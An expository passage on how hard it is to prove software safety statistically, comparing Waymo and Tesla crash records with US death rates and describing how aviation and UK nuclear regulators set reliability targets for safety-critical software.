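Waymo's record supports the claim about injuries, at least for the places and software versions it covers. Its 271 million miles are slightly too few to support the same claim about deaths. Even if none of Waymo's crashes had been fatal, the 95% upper confidence limit on its death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, just above the US average of 1.02. Tesla's customers have driven enough miles to measure a death rate, but their record reflects the combined performance of the software and a supervising driver.

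Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options for regulators: accept a less demanding target for software, or stop asking for statistical proof. Littlewood and Strigini describe examples of both. Civil aviation's guidelines rely on good development practice instead of a numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could verify such a limit with enough confidence. The UK's nuclear guidelines assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A developer can test a claim at that level with 30,000 independent, failure-free demands, which is few enough to repeat for every new version. But the plant then needs separate protection for when the software fails.
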